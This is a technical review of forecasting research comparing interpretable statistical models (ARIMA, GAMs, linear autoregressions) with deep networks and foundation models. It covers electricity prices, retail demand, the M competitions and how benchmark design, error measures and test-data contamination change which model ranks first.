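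A readable model can also include an explicit equation for its uncertainty instead of deriving it from past errors. Hirsch and Ziel's *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (2026) extends LEAR to a whole distribution, with one equation for the level of the price and another for its spread. The spread depends linearly on fuel prices and residual load, so a trader can read from the coefficients how much a rise in gas prices widens the forecast range. Testing such a model under the strict limits would show how much of LEAR's shortfall there comes from linearity and how much from the way its quantiles were added.

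### "Comparable" accuracy in the Norwegian balancing market

Summaries of price studies can understate the difference in error between an interpretable model and its rival. In *Exploring the Interpretability of Forecasting Models for Energy Balancing Market*, Våle, Zhang and colleagues (2025) forecast, eight hours ahead, the prices Norway's grid operator pays for power plants to raise or lower their output when supply and demand diverge. They compared an EBM, the additive model built from boosted trees, with XGBoost and called the EBM's accuracy comparable. The comparison tests how much accuracy is lost by using an additive structure, but it doesn't measure the accuracy gap in the usual sense because XGBoost is not a deep network.

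| Zone and direction | EBM, mean absolute error | XGBoost, mean absolute error | EBM, $R^2$ | XGBoost, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, up | 6.81 | 8.94 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 2, up | 7.21 | 4.88 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 3, up | 10.34 | 4.96 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 4, up | 6.85 | 4.64 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 5, up | 7.79 | 6.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 1, down | 8.45 | 6.99 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2, down | 10.44 | 8.86 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
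| 3, down | 6.26 | 4.56 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 4, down | 5.41 | 4.18 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 5, down | 7.71 | 7.49 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

"Comparable" fairly describes $R^2$, which differs by less than 0.04 in six of the ten cases, but not the mean absolute error, which is higher for the EBM in nine cases and more than twice as high in one.

Mean absolute error and $R^2$ diverge because the balancing price usually equals the day-ahead price, which is one of the inputs. In zone 3, the two prices were equal in 78% of the test intervals for upward adjustments. The published averages imply that the EBM missed by about 9.4 in those intervals and XGBoost by about 2.6. In the remaining 22%, their errors were almost equal, at 13.8 and 13.5. The EBM's many moderate misses raise its mean absolute error but have little effect on $R^2$, which depends mostly on a few huge misses. An additive model has difficulty copying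 one input exactly because its curves for heating demand, month and hour still add small amounts. Forecasting the difference from the day-ahead price, instead of the balancing price itself, might remove much of this problem.

The intervals in which the two prices differ matter most for managing risk. In these intervals, the EBM had the lower mean absolute error in four of the ten cases, but neither model was much use, since repeating the last known price beat both in six cases.

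Våle and colleagues also trained XGBoost on the EBM's errors and added the two outputs. This stacked model had a lower mean absolute error than the EBM in all ten cases and a lower one than XGBoost alone in six. A user can still plot the EBM's curves, but they describe only the EBM's part of the forecast. The XGBoost part, which cut the error by 53% for upward adjustments in zone 3, is as hard to interpret as any other XGBoost model.

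## Learning from many series at once: retail and business demand

Electricity price forecasters work with a few series, each with years of history, whereas a supermarket chain has tens of thousands of sales series, one for each product in each store, and many are short or mostly zeros. The chain's forecasters can fit a separate *local* model to each series or one *global* model to all of them. A foundation model is the extreme case of a global model, because its training series also come from other organisations. In most retail studies the networks are global and the interpretable models are local, so comparing them varies both the type of model and the number of series it is trained on.

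### One equation for every series

A local autoregression has its own coefficients for each series $i$, while a global one uses the same coefficients for all of them:

$$\text{local:}\quad \hat y_{i,t} = c_i + \phi_{i,1}\,y_{i,t-1} + \dots + \phi_{i,p}\,y_{i,t-p}$$

$$\text{global:}\quad \hat y_{i,t} = c + \phi_1\,y_{i,t-1} + \dots + \phi_p\,y_{i,t-p}$$

To estimate the global version, the forecaster divides each series by its typical size, makes every stretch of history a row in one table shared by all the series, and runs a single regression.

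Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, fitted a single linear equation to 617 monthly series together, using data from the first M forecasting competition (1982). With 25 lags, the equation was more accurate than automatic ARIMA, exponential smoothing and the Theta method, each fitted to every series separately. It has 25 coefficients, while the ARIMA models have about 1,600 in total. The comparison slightly favours the single equation because it shows the test error for every number of lags, and a forecaster would have to choose the number in advance.

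The error fell by almost 30% when the number of lags increased from 12 to 13. With 13 lags, the equation can add the change between the same two months a year earlier, $y_{t-12} - y_{t-13}$, to the latest value. That change is large in a seasonal series and close to zero in others, so one equation can forecast both kinds.

A standard result from learning theory helps explain why pooling works. Suppose there are $K$ independent series, each worth $N$ independent observations, and errors lie between 0 and 1. If the forecaster chooses among $M$ candidate functions, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

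$$E_{\text{new data}} < E_{\text{training}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log M + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}$$

A global method that chooses among 1,000 candidates has $M = 1{,}000$. A local method that chooses separately for each of $K$ series has $M = 1{,}000^K$, because every combination of choices is possible. With 1,000 series, 100 observations each and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is 0.007 for the global method and 0.19 for the local one. The global method can therefore use far more lags, or a nonlinear function, before its guarantee becomes as weak as the local method's.

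This is a worst-case bound, so a method with a smaller bound can still have a larger error. Montero-Manso and Hyndman also measured the errors directly on data from M1, M3, M4 and a tourism competition. Local models fitted the training data better than global ones but lost more accuracy on new data, as the bound suggests. Retail series fit the assumption of independence poorly because the same shoppers and holidays affect all of them, and 1,000 series that always moved together would contain no more information than one.

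### What a global model can match

Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove that a single function can reproduce the forecasts of any set of local models, however different the series are. Each local model turns one history into one forecast, so a function that maps each history to its forecast reproduces them all. This holds even when two series have identical histories, because a local method would also give them the same forecast.

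The proof does not show how to find this function or how complicated it must be. Suppose one product's sales follow an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.9 and another's follow one with a coefficient of 0.1. A global equation with one lag uses the same coefficient for both, so it will be wrong for at least one product. A nonlinear function of a long history could estimate how persistent each series is and adjust its forecast. This is a good argument for global networks, because a single model may need to be flexible to fit all the series, even if a linear equation describes each one.

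The history also has to be long enough. If a global model uses only the last 12 values, it must give the same forecast for two products that share those values but differed earlier. The result does not hold for models that use only covariates. Heat raises ice cream sales but does not affect umbrella sales, so no single function of temperature can forecast both.

This last limitation matters for GAMs, but a forecaster can get round it by adding past sales and a separate level for each product. With $s_i$ for a product's average daily sales, a global additive model could be

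$$\frac{\hat y_{i,t}}{s_i} = \beta_i + f_1(\text{price relative to usual}) + f_2(\text{weekday}) + f_3(\text{time of year}) + \phi\,\frac{y_{i,t-7}}{s_i}$$

If the curves and the lag need 30 coefficients, separate models for 30,490 series would need about 915,000, while the shared model needs 30, plus the levels. Pooling also makes the model easier to read, since there is one price curve instead of 30,490. However, that curve describes an average product and may be wrong for a particular one, such as milk. Giving each department its own curves would be a compromise. HNAM, the network for retail planners, also shares its covariate effects across series.

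### The same pooling with and without depth

Linear models can be global too, so researchers can hold pooling fixed and vary only the kind of model. Montero-Manso and Hyndman did this with the 100,000 M4 series, which range from hourly to yearly. The table shows the MASE of one-step-ahead forecasts.

| Model | Fitted to | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | Each series | 0.762 |
| Exponential smoothing | Each series | 0.764 |
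| Linear autoregression | All series | 0.928 |
| Deep network | All series | 0.815 |
| Linear autoregression | All series of one frequency | 0.856 |
| Deep network | All series of one frequency | 0.763 |
| Deep network with added features of each series | All series | 0.760 |

When networks and readable models learn from the same pool of series, the accuracy gap between them is 12% if the pool contains all the series and 11% if each model learns from series of a single frequency. The gap between the best network and the best readable model of any kind is 0.3%. On this very mixed collection, depth made a global model much more accurate, but local ARIMA, which is fitted to each series separately, was almost as accurate as the best global network.

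The 12% may overstate the benefit of depth. The shortest series limited the global models to the last 12 values, so the linear equation lacked the thirteenth lag that had helped it so much on the M1 data. More flexible models generally needed fewer lags to reach the same accuracy. But the network was a plain design with five small hidden layers and no tuning, and a better one might have increased the gap. In tests of every feasible number of lags, networks and cubic equations still beat the global linear model on most of the M1, M3, M4 and tourism datasets.

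Fitting separate equations to groups of series is another way, besides adding depth, to make a global linear model more flexible. Dividing the monthly M4 series into ten random groups, each with its own linear equation, gave lower errors than either a single equation or the local methods. Ten equations are still few enough for a person to read. The gain cannot come from grouping similar series, because the groups were random.

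Pooled training can favor series with large values, which can distort such comparisons. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 cartons of milk and 10 jars of saffron a day, and a model's forecasts for both are 10% too low. The squared errors are 10,000 and 1, so training concentrates on milk. Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models*, show that many networks rescale their inputs but reintroduce this imbalance by computing the training error after converting the forecasts back to the original units. Computing the error on the rescaled values requires changing one line of code. This change lowered the MASE in all 24 of the team's pretraining comparisons, by an average of 21.9% on data from the M competitions.

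A difference of that size could reverse the result of many comparisons in this field. Whether the correction helps a shop depends on its aims, because MASE gives saffron the same weight as milk, however much of each the shop sells. In a smaller test by Montero-Manso and Hyndman, rescaling reduced a network's MASE by 5% but raised its absolute error in the original units by 2%.

### From M3 to M5

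The M competitions are the best-known evidence comparing simple and complex forecasting methods. M3, published in 2000, had 3,003 series from business, finance, economics and demography. The Theta method won, with an error about 4% lower than a simple average of three exponential-smoothing methods. According to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page, the organisers reached much the same conclusions as in the earlier contests, where complex methods had not reliably beaten simple ones. M3 provides little evidence about neural networks, though, because only one neural-network researcher took part.

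In M4, held in 2018, the winning error was close to 10% lower than that of the same kind of average. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that all six entries based purely on machine learning did worse than this average. The winner was a hybrid, which Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, describes. For monthly and other seasonal data, each series has its own level $l_t$ and seasonal factors $s_t$, which exponential smoothing updates. A recurrent network with weights shared across series supplies the rest:

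$$\hat y_{t+h} = l_t \times s_{t+h} \times \exp\big(\mathrm{NN}_h(\mathbf{x})\big)$$

If the level is 200, December's factor is 1.5 and the network's output is 0.02, the forecast is 200 × 1.5 × 1.02 = 306. One procedure trains the local and global parts together. A user can interpret the level and the seasonal factors but not the network's adjustment. The submitted forecasts were averages over many such models.

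M4 provides no evidence about ARIMAX, or about GAMs that use weather or prices. Its series came without dates, so entrants could not even use the month or the day of the week. The only extra information was a label such as "finance".

The M5 competition added covariates in 2020. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that 5,507 teams forecast 28 days of sales at the American retailer Walmart. The data cover 3,049 products in ten stores, which makes 30,490 series. Adding these up by product, department, store and state brings the total to 42,840 series at 12 levels of detail. The covariates were prices, holidays and other events, and the days on which shoppers could use federal food benefits.

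The winner, a South Korean undergraduate, combined 220 boosted-tree models built with LightGBM, each trained on all the series in one store or in part of one. The overall error was 22.4% lower than the best statistical benchmark's, exponential smoothing fitted to each product in each store. The third-placed team averaged 43 recurrent networks. The table shows weighted RMSSE, which here scales errors by those of a forecast that repeats the previous day's value.

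| Model | Fitted to | Covariates | Total sales | Single products in single stores | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | Each product in each store | None | 0.426 | 0.915 | 0.671 |
| ARIMA | Total sales | None | 0.615 | 0.910 | 0.796 |
| ARIMAX | Total sales | Two | 0.374 | 0.912 | 0.691 |
| Organisers' local networks | Each product in each store | None | 0.892 | 0.943 | 0.977 |
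| Organisers' global network | All products and stores | None | 0.882 | 0.920 | 0.961 |
| Third-placed networks | All products and stores | Prices, calendar, events | 0.236 | 0.875 | 0.536 |
| Winning boosted trees | Stores and parts of stores | Prices, calendar, events | 0.199 | 0.884 | 0.520 |

The third-placed networks were 20% more accurate than exponential smoothing, but the organisers' global network was 43% less accurate. That network used little more than 14 days of past sales as input, and pooling alone made it only 2% more accurate than its local counterpart, which was trained on each series separately.

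Most of the 20% gap comes from aggregate sales, and for single products in single stores it is about 4%. Each level has the same weight in the overall score, so the 154 series at the nine most aggregated levels make up three quarters of it. Total sales is one series over one 28-day period, which is weak evidence for any ranking. When every series counts equally, exponential smoothing had a better average rank than nine of the top 50 teams, including the runner-up. Still, the leading methods' overall advantage is too consistent to be luck, since 42 teams beat exponential smoothing by more than 15%.

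The M5 organisers gave ARIMAX two covariates: the number of states in which shoppers could use food benefits that day, and whether there was a special event. They fitted the model only to total sales and divided its forecast among products according to their recent shares. The covariates cut the error for total sales by 39% but made no difference for single products, which is unsurprising because the model did not include product prices. A retailer would more naturally fit an ARIMAX model to each product, using its own price and promotions, but M5 did not test that.

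M5 also had no GAM among its 24 benchmarks. The closest entry with an available description, in 36th place, mixed a Prophet-like model with boosted trees. The team in 17th place averaged LightGBM with a pooled regression. This suggests that a global linear model can contribute to a strong forecast, but it does not show how well such a model does alone. The leading entries differed from the benchmarks in pooling, covariates, nonlinearity, averaging and tuning all at once. Makridakis and colleagues attribute a notable part of the winner's advantage over a standard method for irregular demand to seasonality and covariates, and think pooling and nonlinearity probably explain the rest. M5 therefore shows that a well-built global model can beat local exponential smoothing by a fifth, but not how much of that advantage an interpretable global model would lose.

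### Store sales and truck orders

*Striking a balance* (Arantes, González-Manteiga and colleagues, 2025) compares linear regression, XGBoost and a linear model adjusted to match XGBoost's predictions, using each to forecast daily sales at the Rossmann chain from promotions, holidays and store features. The third model is an attempt to make XGBoost's boosted trees readable, and the paper recommends it as a good compromise. However, with the same inputs, no linear equation can have a lower squared error on the training data than ordinary least squares fitted directly to sales. Matching XGBoost may filter out some noise and so help on new data, but it cannot give a linear equation curves or interactions that its inputs lack.

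In *Time-Series Forecasting for Industrial Demand*, Andersson and Persson (2025) made a broader comparison using ten years of monthly orders at a commercial vehicle maker. They forecast 35 series up to 12 months ahead and tested the forecasts on 2024. The covariates were economic growth and the company's own forecasts of total vehicle registrations, in the versions available at the time. ARIMA and exponential smoothing were local, and the other models were global. The table gives the root mean squared error over all series. TimeXer is a transformer designed for covariates, and N-HiTS is a successor of N-BEATS.

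| Model | Without covariates | With covariates |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA | 367 | 331 |
| Exponential smoothing | 370 | – |
| LightGBM | 362 | 308 |
| XGBoost | 360 | 375 |
| TimeXer | 379 | 410 |
| Temporal fusion transformer | 423 | 409 |
| N-HiTS | 528 | 468 |

On the truck data, the best network's error was 3% higher than ARIMA's without covariates and 24% higher with them. Adding covariates lowered ARIMA's error by 10% but raised TimeXer's by 8%. The amount of data may explain the contrast with M5, since the truck networks learned from about 4,200 monthly values, whereas M5 had up to 58 million daily ones.

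These averages depend mostly on a few series. When ARIMA uses covariates, three of the 35 series account for about 94% of its total squared error: all European orders, the largest product group, and that group's main type of power supply. These three overlap, with each containing most of the next, so the ranking largely reflects one series in one year.

The study's other score, the symmetric percentage error, has the opposite weakness. It divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value, so when actual orders are zero, any forecast above zero, however small, gets the worst possible score of 2. Without covariates, ARIMA had the best average, 0.88, compared with 0.92 for LightGBM. But in one European series with no orders, ARIMA forecast exactly zero and scored 0, while every other model scored 2. If ARIMA had also scored 2 there, its average would have been 0.94.

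The horizon makes a clearer difference. With covariates, ARIMA and LightGBM had almost the same root mean squared error one to three months ahead (305 and 309) and identical errors four to six months ahead, so a planner scheduling production for the next two quarters would have lost no accuracy by using ARIMA. Ten to twelve months ahead, LightGBM's error was 19% lower (308 against 380). Andersson and Persson did not test a global linear model or a GAM, so this advantage could come from the trees' flexibility or simply from learning from all 35 series.

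## How benchmark design changes the winner

Three overlapping series largely determined the ranking in the truck study, so a test without them might have had a different winner. Evaluators also choose the covariates, the competing models, the level of detail and the error measure. Several studies have varied one of these choices at a time and measured how much the result changed.

### How a linear model overtook the transformers

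In 2021 and 2022, most new models for forecasting hundreds of steps ahead were transformers. Their developers copied the evaluation used for Informer, a transformer published in 2021. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) describes this evaluation as a fixed set of datasets, horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, and squared and absolute errors averaged over all test windows. The nine usual datasets cover household and business electricity use, road traffic, weather, exchange rates, influenza-like illness, and the temperature and load of electrical transformers (in four versions).

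Each new model beat the previous transformers and some classical methods. But the classical methods forecast one step at a time and fed each forecast back in as an input, so their errors accumulated over as many as 720 steps. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, suspected that the transformers won mainly because they predicted all the steps at once. To check, they gave a linear model the same ability:

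$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = W\mathbf{x}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ holds the last $L$ values, $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ holds the next $H$, and $W$ has one weight for each pair of input and output values. All series in a dataset share the same weights. The DLinear version splits the input into a moving average and a remainder, applies a separate $W$ to each and adds the results. The table shows mean squared errors on standardised data for 96-step forecasts. FEDformer was usually the best of the five transformers tested.

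| Dataset | Repeat last value | FEDformer | DLinear | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 1.588 | 0.193 | 0.140 | −38% |
| Road traffic | 2.723 | 0.587 | 0.410 | −43% |
| Weather | 0.259 | 0.217 | 0.176 | −23% |
| Exchange rates | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.081 | −83% |
| Electrical transformer, hourly | 1.295 | 0.376 | 0.375 | 0% |

Squared errors make these gaps look large. In root mean squared error, the gap for electricity is −17%. On exchange rates, repeating the last value did as well as DLinear, so that dataset mostly tests whether a model can avoid forecasting a trend that isn't there. Randomly shuffling the past exchange rates did not change FEDformer's error, which suggests that it did not use their order.

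The comparison was uneven, however, because the linear models received the last 336 values and the transformers only the last 96. In hourly data, that is two weeks against four days. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) later ran DLinear with 96 values in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*. Its squared error was 0.195 on electricity, slightly worse than FEDformer's published 0.193, and 0.648 on traffic, clearly worse than FEDformer's 0.587. DLinear's lead on these two datasets therefore seems to come from the longer window, although the two studies may differ in other details. Zeng and colleagues gave the transformers the shorter window because the transformers' errors stayed level or rose when it grew. Their result is best read as showing that a linear model could use two weeks of history and the transformers of the time could not.

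With 336 past values as input, PatchTST, a patch-based transformer published in 2022, had 10% lower squared error than DLinear on traffic and 14% lower on weather, according to results collected in *Self-Supervised Learning for Time Series* (2024). However, *Revisiting Long-term Time Series Forecasting* (2023) concluded that the newer networks were not significantly better than linear models on the common benchmarks. It found that linear models struggle when a series has no regular cycle or when the series in one dataset have cycles of different lengths.

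Moretti and colleagues then compared linear models with tuned networks, giving them all the same inputs. Among models that forecast each series from its own past, the best network beat the best linear model in root mean squared error by 3% on electricity and by 8% on both traffic and solar power. On weather, a linear model with a separate regression for each variable beat the best network by 1%. The other models shared weights between variables as different as humidity and air pressure.

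All these results come from a narrow range of data. The four electrical transformer datasets cover the same two devices at two sampling rates. A 720-step horizon means five days for weather, a month for traffic and about two years for exchange rates, regardless of what a user needs. The test sets are also smaller than they look because successive windows start one step apart and overlap almost completely, as *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (2026) explains. The traffic test period has about 3,500 hours, enough for fewer than five separate 720-hour forecasts, and the exchange-rate test period has room for two 720-step forecasts.

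When a benchmark uses only a few datasets, the choice of datasets alone can determine which model wins. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth et al., 2025) cites a study in which a careful choice of four datasets could make any one of 46% of the tested models appear best. The rankings of deep networks depended more on this choice than the rankings of classical methods did.

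### Who receives the covariates

None of the long-horizon tasks includes covariates such as weather forecasts or prices, and neither does GIFT-Eval, a 2024 suite of 97 tasks for foundation models. Covariates appear in 46 of the 100 tasks in *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025). They change over time in 42 of these tasks and are fixed attributes, such as a restaurant's location, in the other four.

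On those 42 tasks, Shchur and colleagues ran two foundation models with and without the covariates. They report a skill score, which is the percentage by which a model's error is below that of the seasonal naive forecast, averaged geometrically over tasks. The errors are quantile losses, scaled like MASE.

| Model | Skill without covariates | Skill with covariates | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
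| Chronos-2 | 40.9% | 47.0% | 10% |
| TabPFN-TS | 34.1% | 42.5% | 13% |

Chronos-2 is better than TabPFN-TS when both models have covariates or neither does, but TabPFN-TS is better when only it has them. Forecasting several related series jointly, which most other suites do test, reduced Chronos-2's error by only about 1%.

Even calendar variables can distort a comparison. iTransformer's original code uses them, but DLinear's does not. On solar power, Moretti and colleagues found that the two models' squared errors differed by 20% when both had calendar inputs and by 22% when neither did. The gap was 31% when each model was run in its original form, so about a third of it came from the calendar inputs rather than the network's design.

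Giving each series its own weights can also change which model wins. The original version of TimeMixer, a network built from multilayer perceptrons, has such weights, but iTransformer does not. In that comparison, TimeMixer had the lower squared error on electricity use, 0.151 against 0.154. When Moretti and colleagues gave both models series-specific weights, iTransformer had the lower error, 0.139 against 0.151. It also had the lower error when they removed these weights from both models, 0.154 against 0.180. Few papers mention whether a model has series-specific weights, so readers often have to check the code.

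### Which models stand for the interpretable side

The choice of baseline can matter more than any of this. *Self-Supervised Learning for Time Series* also reports a squared error of 1.448 for ARIMA on traffic. PatchTST's error was 75% lower than ARIMA's but only 10% lower than DLinear's. A paper that used ARIMA as its only interpretable model could report a large accuracy gap on a dataset where another linear model performs nearly as well as the deep network.

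To judge an ARIMA baseline, readers need to know which covariates it received, how much history it used, and who tuned it. In fev-bench, the automatic ARIMA models used at most the last 1,000 values (about six weeks of hourly data) to save time, while Chronos-2 could use 8,192. ARIMA exceeded a six-hour limit on four tasks, so Shchur and colleagues substituted the seasonal naive score. They do not state whether ARIMA received covariates.

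Across all 100 tasks, Chronos-2's MASE was 27% lower than that of automatic ARIMA and 23% lower than that of a combination of simple statistical models. TimesFM-2.5, which used no covariates, was about 17% ahead of the combination. On this suite, the networks' advantage is over automatic methods with short histories. The suite includes the five electricity price datasets of Lago and colleagues but not LEAR. It also includes data from the 2012 and 2014 energy forecasting competitions, where GAMs did well, but it doesn't include a GAM.

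When a benchmark includes an additive model, it is often Prophet. In the Texas load test, using Prophet instead of seasonal ARIMA would have almost tripled the accuracy gap. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) reports a similar effect in monthly sales to business customers. The RMSSE gap between DeepAR, the best network, and Prophet was 35%, compared with 4% between DeepAR and IMAPA, which averages smoothed forecasts made at several time scales. Prophet came last of 25 methods, behind even the seasonal naive forecast. Its inputs did not include lagged sales, so this result is weak evidence about how a GAM that uses them would perform.

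In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (2026), Rob Hyndman regards weak baselines as the biggest problem in the literature on foundation models. He follows a 2024 critique by Christoph Bergmeir, which found that many papers leave out the statistical benchmarks, implement them badly or drop the averaging that made them strong. Several of the demand studies have the opposite flaw, comparing a carefully built GAM with a small or untuned network.

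### One total or 1,887 customers

Islam and Mohammed work for Field Nation, an American marketplace where companies hire technicians. They wanted to know how far evaluation choices alone could change the ranking of forecasting methods. They used data from January 2021 to July 2026 to forecast the monthly value of each customer's completed work up to six months ahead. They compared 25 methods, including classical and intermittent-demand methods, boosted trees, two trained networks and six foundation models.

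One company's existing method takes the value from the same month last year and adjusts it for recent growth, a calculation a person can do by hand. For forecasts of the company's total, this method ranked second of 19, and none of the others was significantly better. For forecasts of 1,887 individual customers, it ranked 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better.

The two evaluations also differed in their lists of methods, cut-off dates and error measures. Islam and Mohammed repeated both with the same 19 methods and eight cut-off dates. The simple method again ranked second on the total, and it ranked 17th for single customers. Ranking the total by RMSSE, the measure used for customers, moved it up to first. Weighting customers by their size raised it only from 23rd to 20th of 25.

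Customers' ups and downs largely cancel in the total, as households' do in national demand. The total typically changes by 7% of its average level in a month, compared with 32% for the median customer. Almost any method can easily forecast a smooth seasonal total. To find where the ranking changes, Islam and Mohammed divided all 5,779 customers into groups and scored forecasts of each group's total. The table shows the simple method's rank among the 19 methods.

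| Number of groups | Customers per group | Rank, groups sorted by size | Rank, random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,779 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1,156 | 14 | 6 |
| 25 | 231 | 14 | 10 |
| 125 | 46 | 16 | 15 |
| 625 | 9 | 16 | 16 |

Sorting by size makes the ranking fall sooner, perhaps because a few large accounts dominate some groups. Random groups each contain a similar mix of accounts, and their totals stay smoother for longer.

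The number of errors also affects the significance tests. The test on the total used 126 errors, and the test on customers used 66,068. The larger test could detect a difference about 23 times smaller if the errors were independent, but they are not, because the same month affects many customers. When Islam and Mohammed averaged the differences within each month before testing, all 19 methods still remained significantly better.

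The best method also depended on the customer's buying pattern. N-HiTS did best where demand was regular, DeepAR where amounts varied a lot, and IMAPA where orders were infrequent but similar in size. For each customer, the company averages the forecasts of the three methods with the lowest past errors. This achieved 55% of the improvement over the simple method that a perfect choice would have achieved. Using DeepAR for everyone achieved 52%, so most of the benefit came from replacing the simple method and very little from matching methods to customers.

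Outsiders cannot repeat the main study because the company's data are private, but Islam and Mohammed ran their published code on the M5 sales data, summed to months. A simple method of the same kind ranked first of seven for total sales and last for single products in single stores. When they added five foundation models, it ranked second of 12 for total sales, behind the foundation model FlowState, and was still last for single products, where a damped form of exponential smoothing came first. The reversal was weaker for Australian tourism, where even the most detailed series are smooth. The simple method again fell from first to last, but only one of its six competitors was significantly better.

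The study offers limited evidence on interpretability because it includes no ARIMA, ARIMAX or spline GAM, and its only trained networks are DeepAR and N-HiTS. It does show how the rank of one interpretable method depends on the level of detail. The best interpretable method stayed close to the networks for single customers and beat them for single products in M5, so finer detail does not by itself favour networks.

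### Medians, means and quantiles

Forecasting the median minimises expected absolute error, while forecasting the mean minimises expected squared error, as the electricity price benchmark showed. The choice of error measure alone can therefore reverse the accuracy gap. Suppose a shop's daily sales of a product are equally likely to be 0, 0, 1, 2 or 7. The median is 1 and the mean is 2, so a model that always forecasts 1 will have the lower expected absolute error, but one that always forecasts 2 will have the lower expected squared error.

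| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (median) | 1.8 | 7.8 | 2.79 |
| 2 (mean) | 2.0 | 6.8 | 2.61 |

A small increase in the forecast raises the absolute error for every outcome below it and lowers the error for every outcome above it by the same amount. The total absolute error is therefore lowest at the median, where equally many outcomes lie on each side. Squared error gives distant outcomes more influence. The average of $(y-f)^2$ has the slope $-2(\bar y - f)$, so it is lowest when the forecast $f$ equals the mean $\bar y$. If a network forecasts 1 and a linear model forecasts 2, the accuracy gap is 10% by absolute error and −7% by root mean squared error, even though neither model uses more information than the other.

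The same conflict occurs in real comparisons. In the weather test by Moretti and colleagues, the separate linear regressions had a lower squared error than PatchTST (0.144 against 0.148) but a higher absolute error (0.209 against 0.195). PatchTST is therefore the better choice for a user who loses money in proportion to the size of each error, while the regressions are slightly better for one who mainly wants to avoid large errors.

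Scoring models on a range of quantiles can change their ranking again. On fev-bench, Shchur and colleagues report how often each model beats a randomly chosen competitor. By MASE, CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, won in 52% of cases and automatic ARIMA in 36%. By quantile loss, ARIMA led with 41% to CatBoost's 34%. In the marketplace study, the rankings by prediction intervals and by point forecasts had a correlation of only 0.39 overall and 0.02 for customers with infrequent orders.

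How a suite combines its scores also matters. On fev-bench, automatic exponential smoothing beat more of its competitors on quantile loss than the Theta method did, but its average error was 27% above the seasonal naive forecast's, while Theta's was 5% below it. A few very large errors can explain such a result, because counting wins ignores how badly a model loses.

A correctly calculated error score can still make an unhelpful forecast look good. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) show a TimesFM-2.5 forecast that missed every spike in the series but had a MASE of 0.66. Mistakes in the calculation are harder to spot. Islam and Mohammed at first found that their company's selection rule was worse than no selection at all, because they had divided the rule's errors by the naive forecast's mean absolute error and the other methods' errors by the naive forecast's root mean squared error. The second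 divisor is larger, so it made the other methods' scores lower.

### Test data the networks have already seen

An ARIMAX model or a GAM learns only from the data that the evaluator supplies, but a foundation model may have been pretrained on the test data, a problem called *contamination*. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets used with 22 foundation models and found that only 6% of them, about 24, had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any model. For example, two models were pretrained on Australian electricity demand, and two others were tested on it for zero-shot forecasting.

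The overlap is hard to detect because one collection of electricity readings circulates under three names, and other datasets reappear rescaled or averaged to a different frequency. Meyer and colleagues cite documented cases in which leakage improved test scores by more than half.

A model can also gain accuracy from related series if its training data cover the test period. In an experiment on public transport in Madrid, researchers withheld all data on metro passengers and trained a model on bus, road and train passengers. The mean absolute error for the metro was 439 when the training data ended before the test period and 248, or 43% lower, when they extended into it. The overlap helped because the same holidays and strikes affect all forms of transport.

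Madrid is an extreme case because nearly all the training series were related to the target, so Meyer and colleagues also tested a case where a much smaller share were. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, seven of them stock indices, and used it to forecast the American S&P 500 in early 2020. The average error up to 1 May was about 190 when the seven indices continued through 2020, compared with 217 when they stopped in December 2019. Including the crash in the training data therefore reduced the error by 12%, about the size of many accuracy gaps between models. After 1 May the errors were almost equal.

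Contamination may not explain the lead of foundation models in general. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the size of its effect on the models in use is unknown. TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai-2 still came third and fourth on the private marketplace data, though their RMSSE was less than 1% below that of IMAPA. In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) used two years of unpublished electricity readings from one home. A small network trained on these readings had an error 5% lower than that of a fine-tuned TimesFM with 10,000 times as many parameters. They then published the readings, so later models may train on them.

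### How much the newer suites have fixed

The builders of recent suites know these problems and have addressed several of them. TIME is the suite of Qiao and colleagues.

| Suite | Tasks | With covariates | Protection against contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon benchmark | 36 | 0 | None |
| GIFT-Eval | 97 | 0 | A separate pretraining collection, and disclosure by developers |
| TIME | 98 | 0 | Datasets that earlier suites rarely or never used |
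| fev-bench | 100 | 46 | Disclosure by developers, and replacement of affected scores |

Fev-bench averages over up to 20 cut-off dates per task and reports how much each comparison would vary with a different selection of tasks. TIME replaces fixed horizons with ones suited to each application. Qiao and colleagues found that newer versions of Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai beat the older ones on their fresh data, which suggests that the improvement is real and not a product of familiar benchmarks.

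Shchur and colleagues argue that the only practical way for a public benchmark to handle contamination is to rely on developers to disclose it. Secret test data would prevent developers from seeing where their models fail, and forecasts of the real future take months to score. If a developer reports that a model's training data overlaps with a task, fev-bench replaces the model's score on that task with the score of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. Excluding the ten affected tasks and Moirai-2, which had too much overlap, did not change the ranking of the remaining models.

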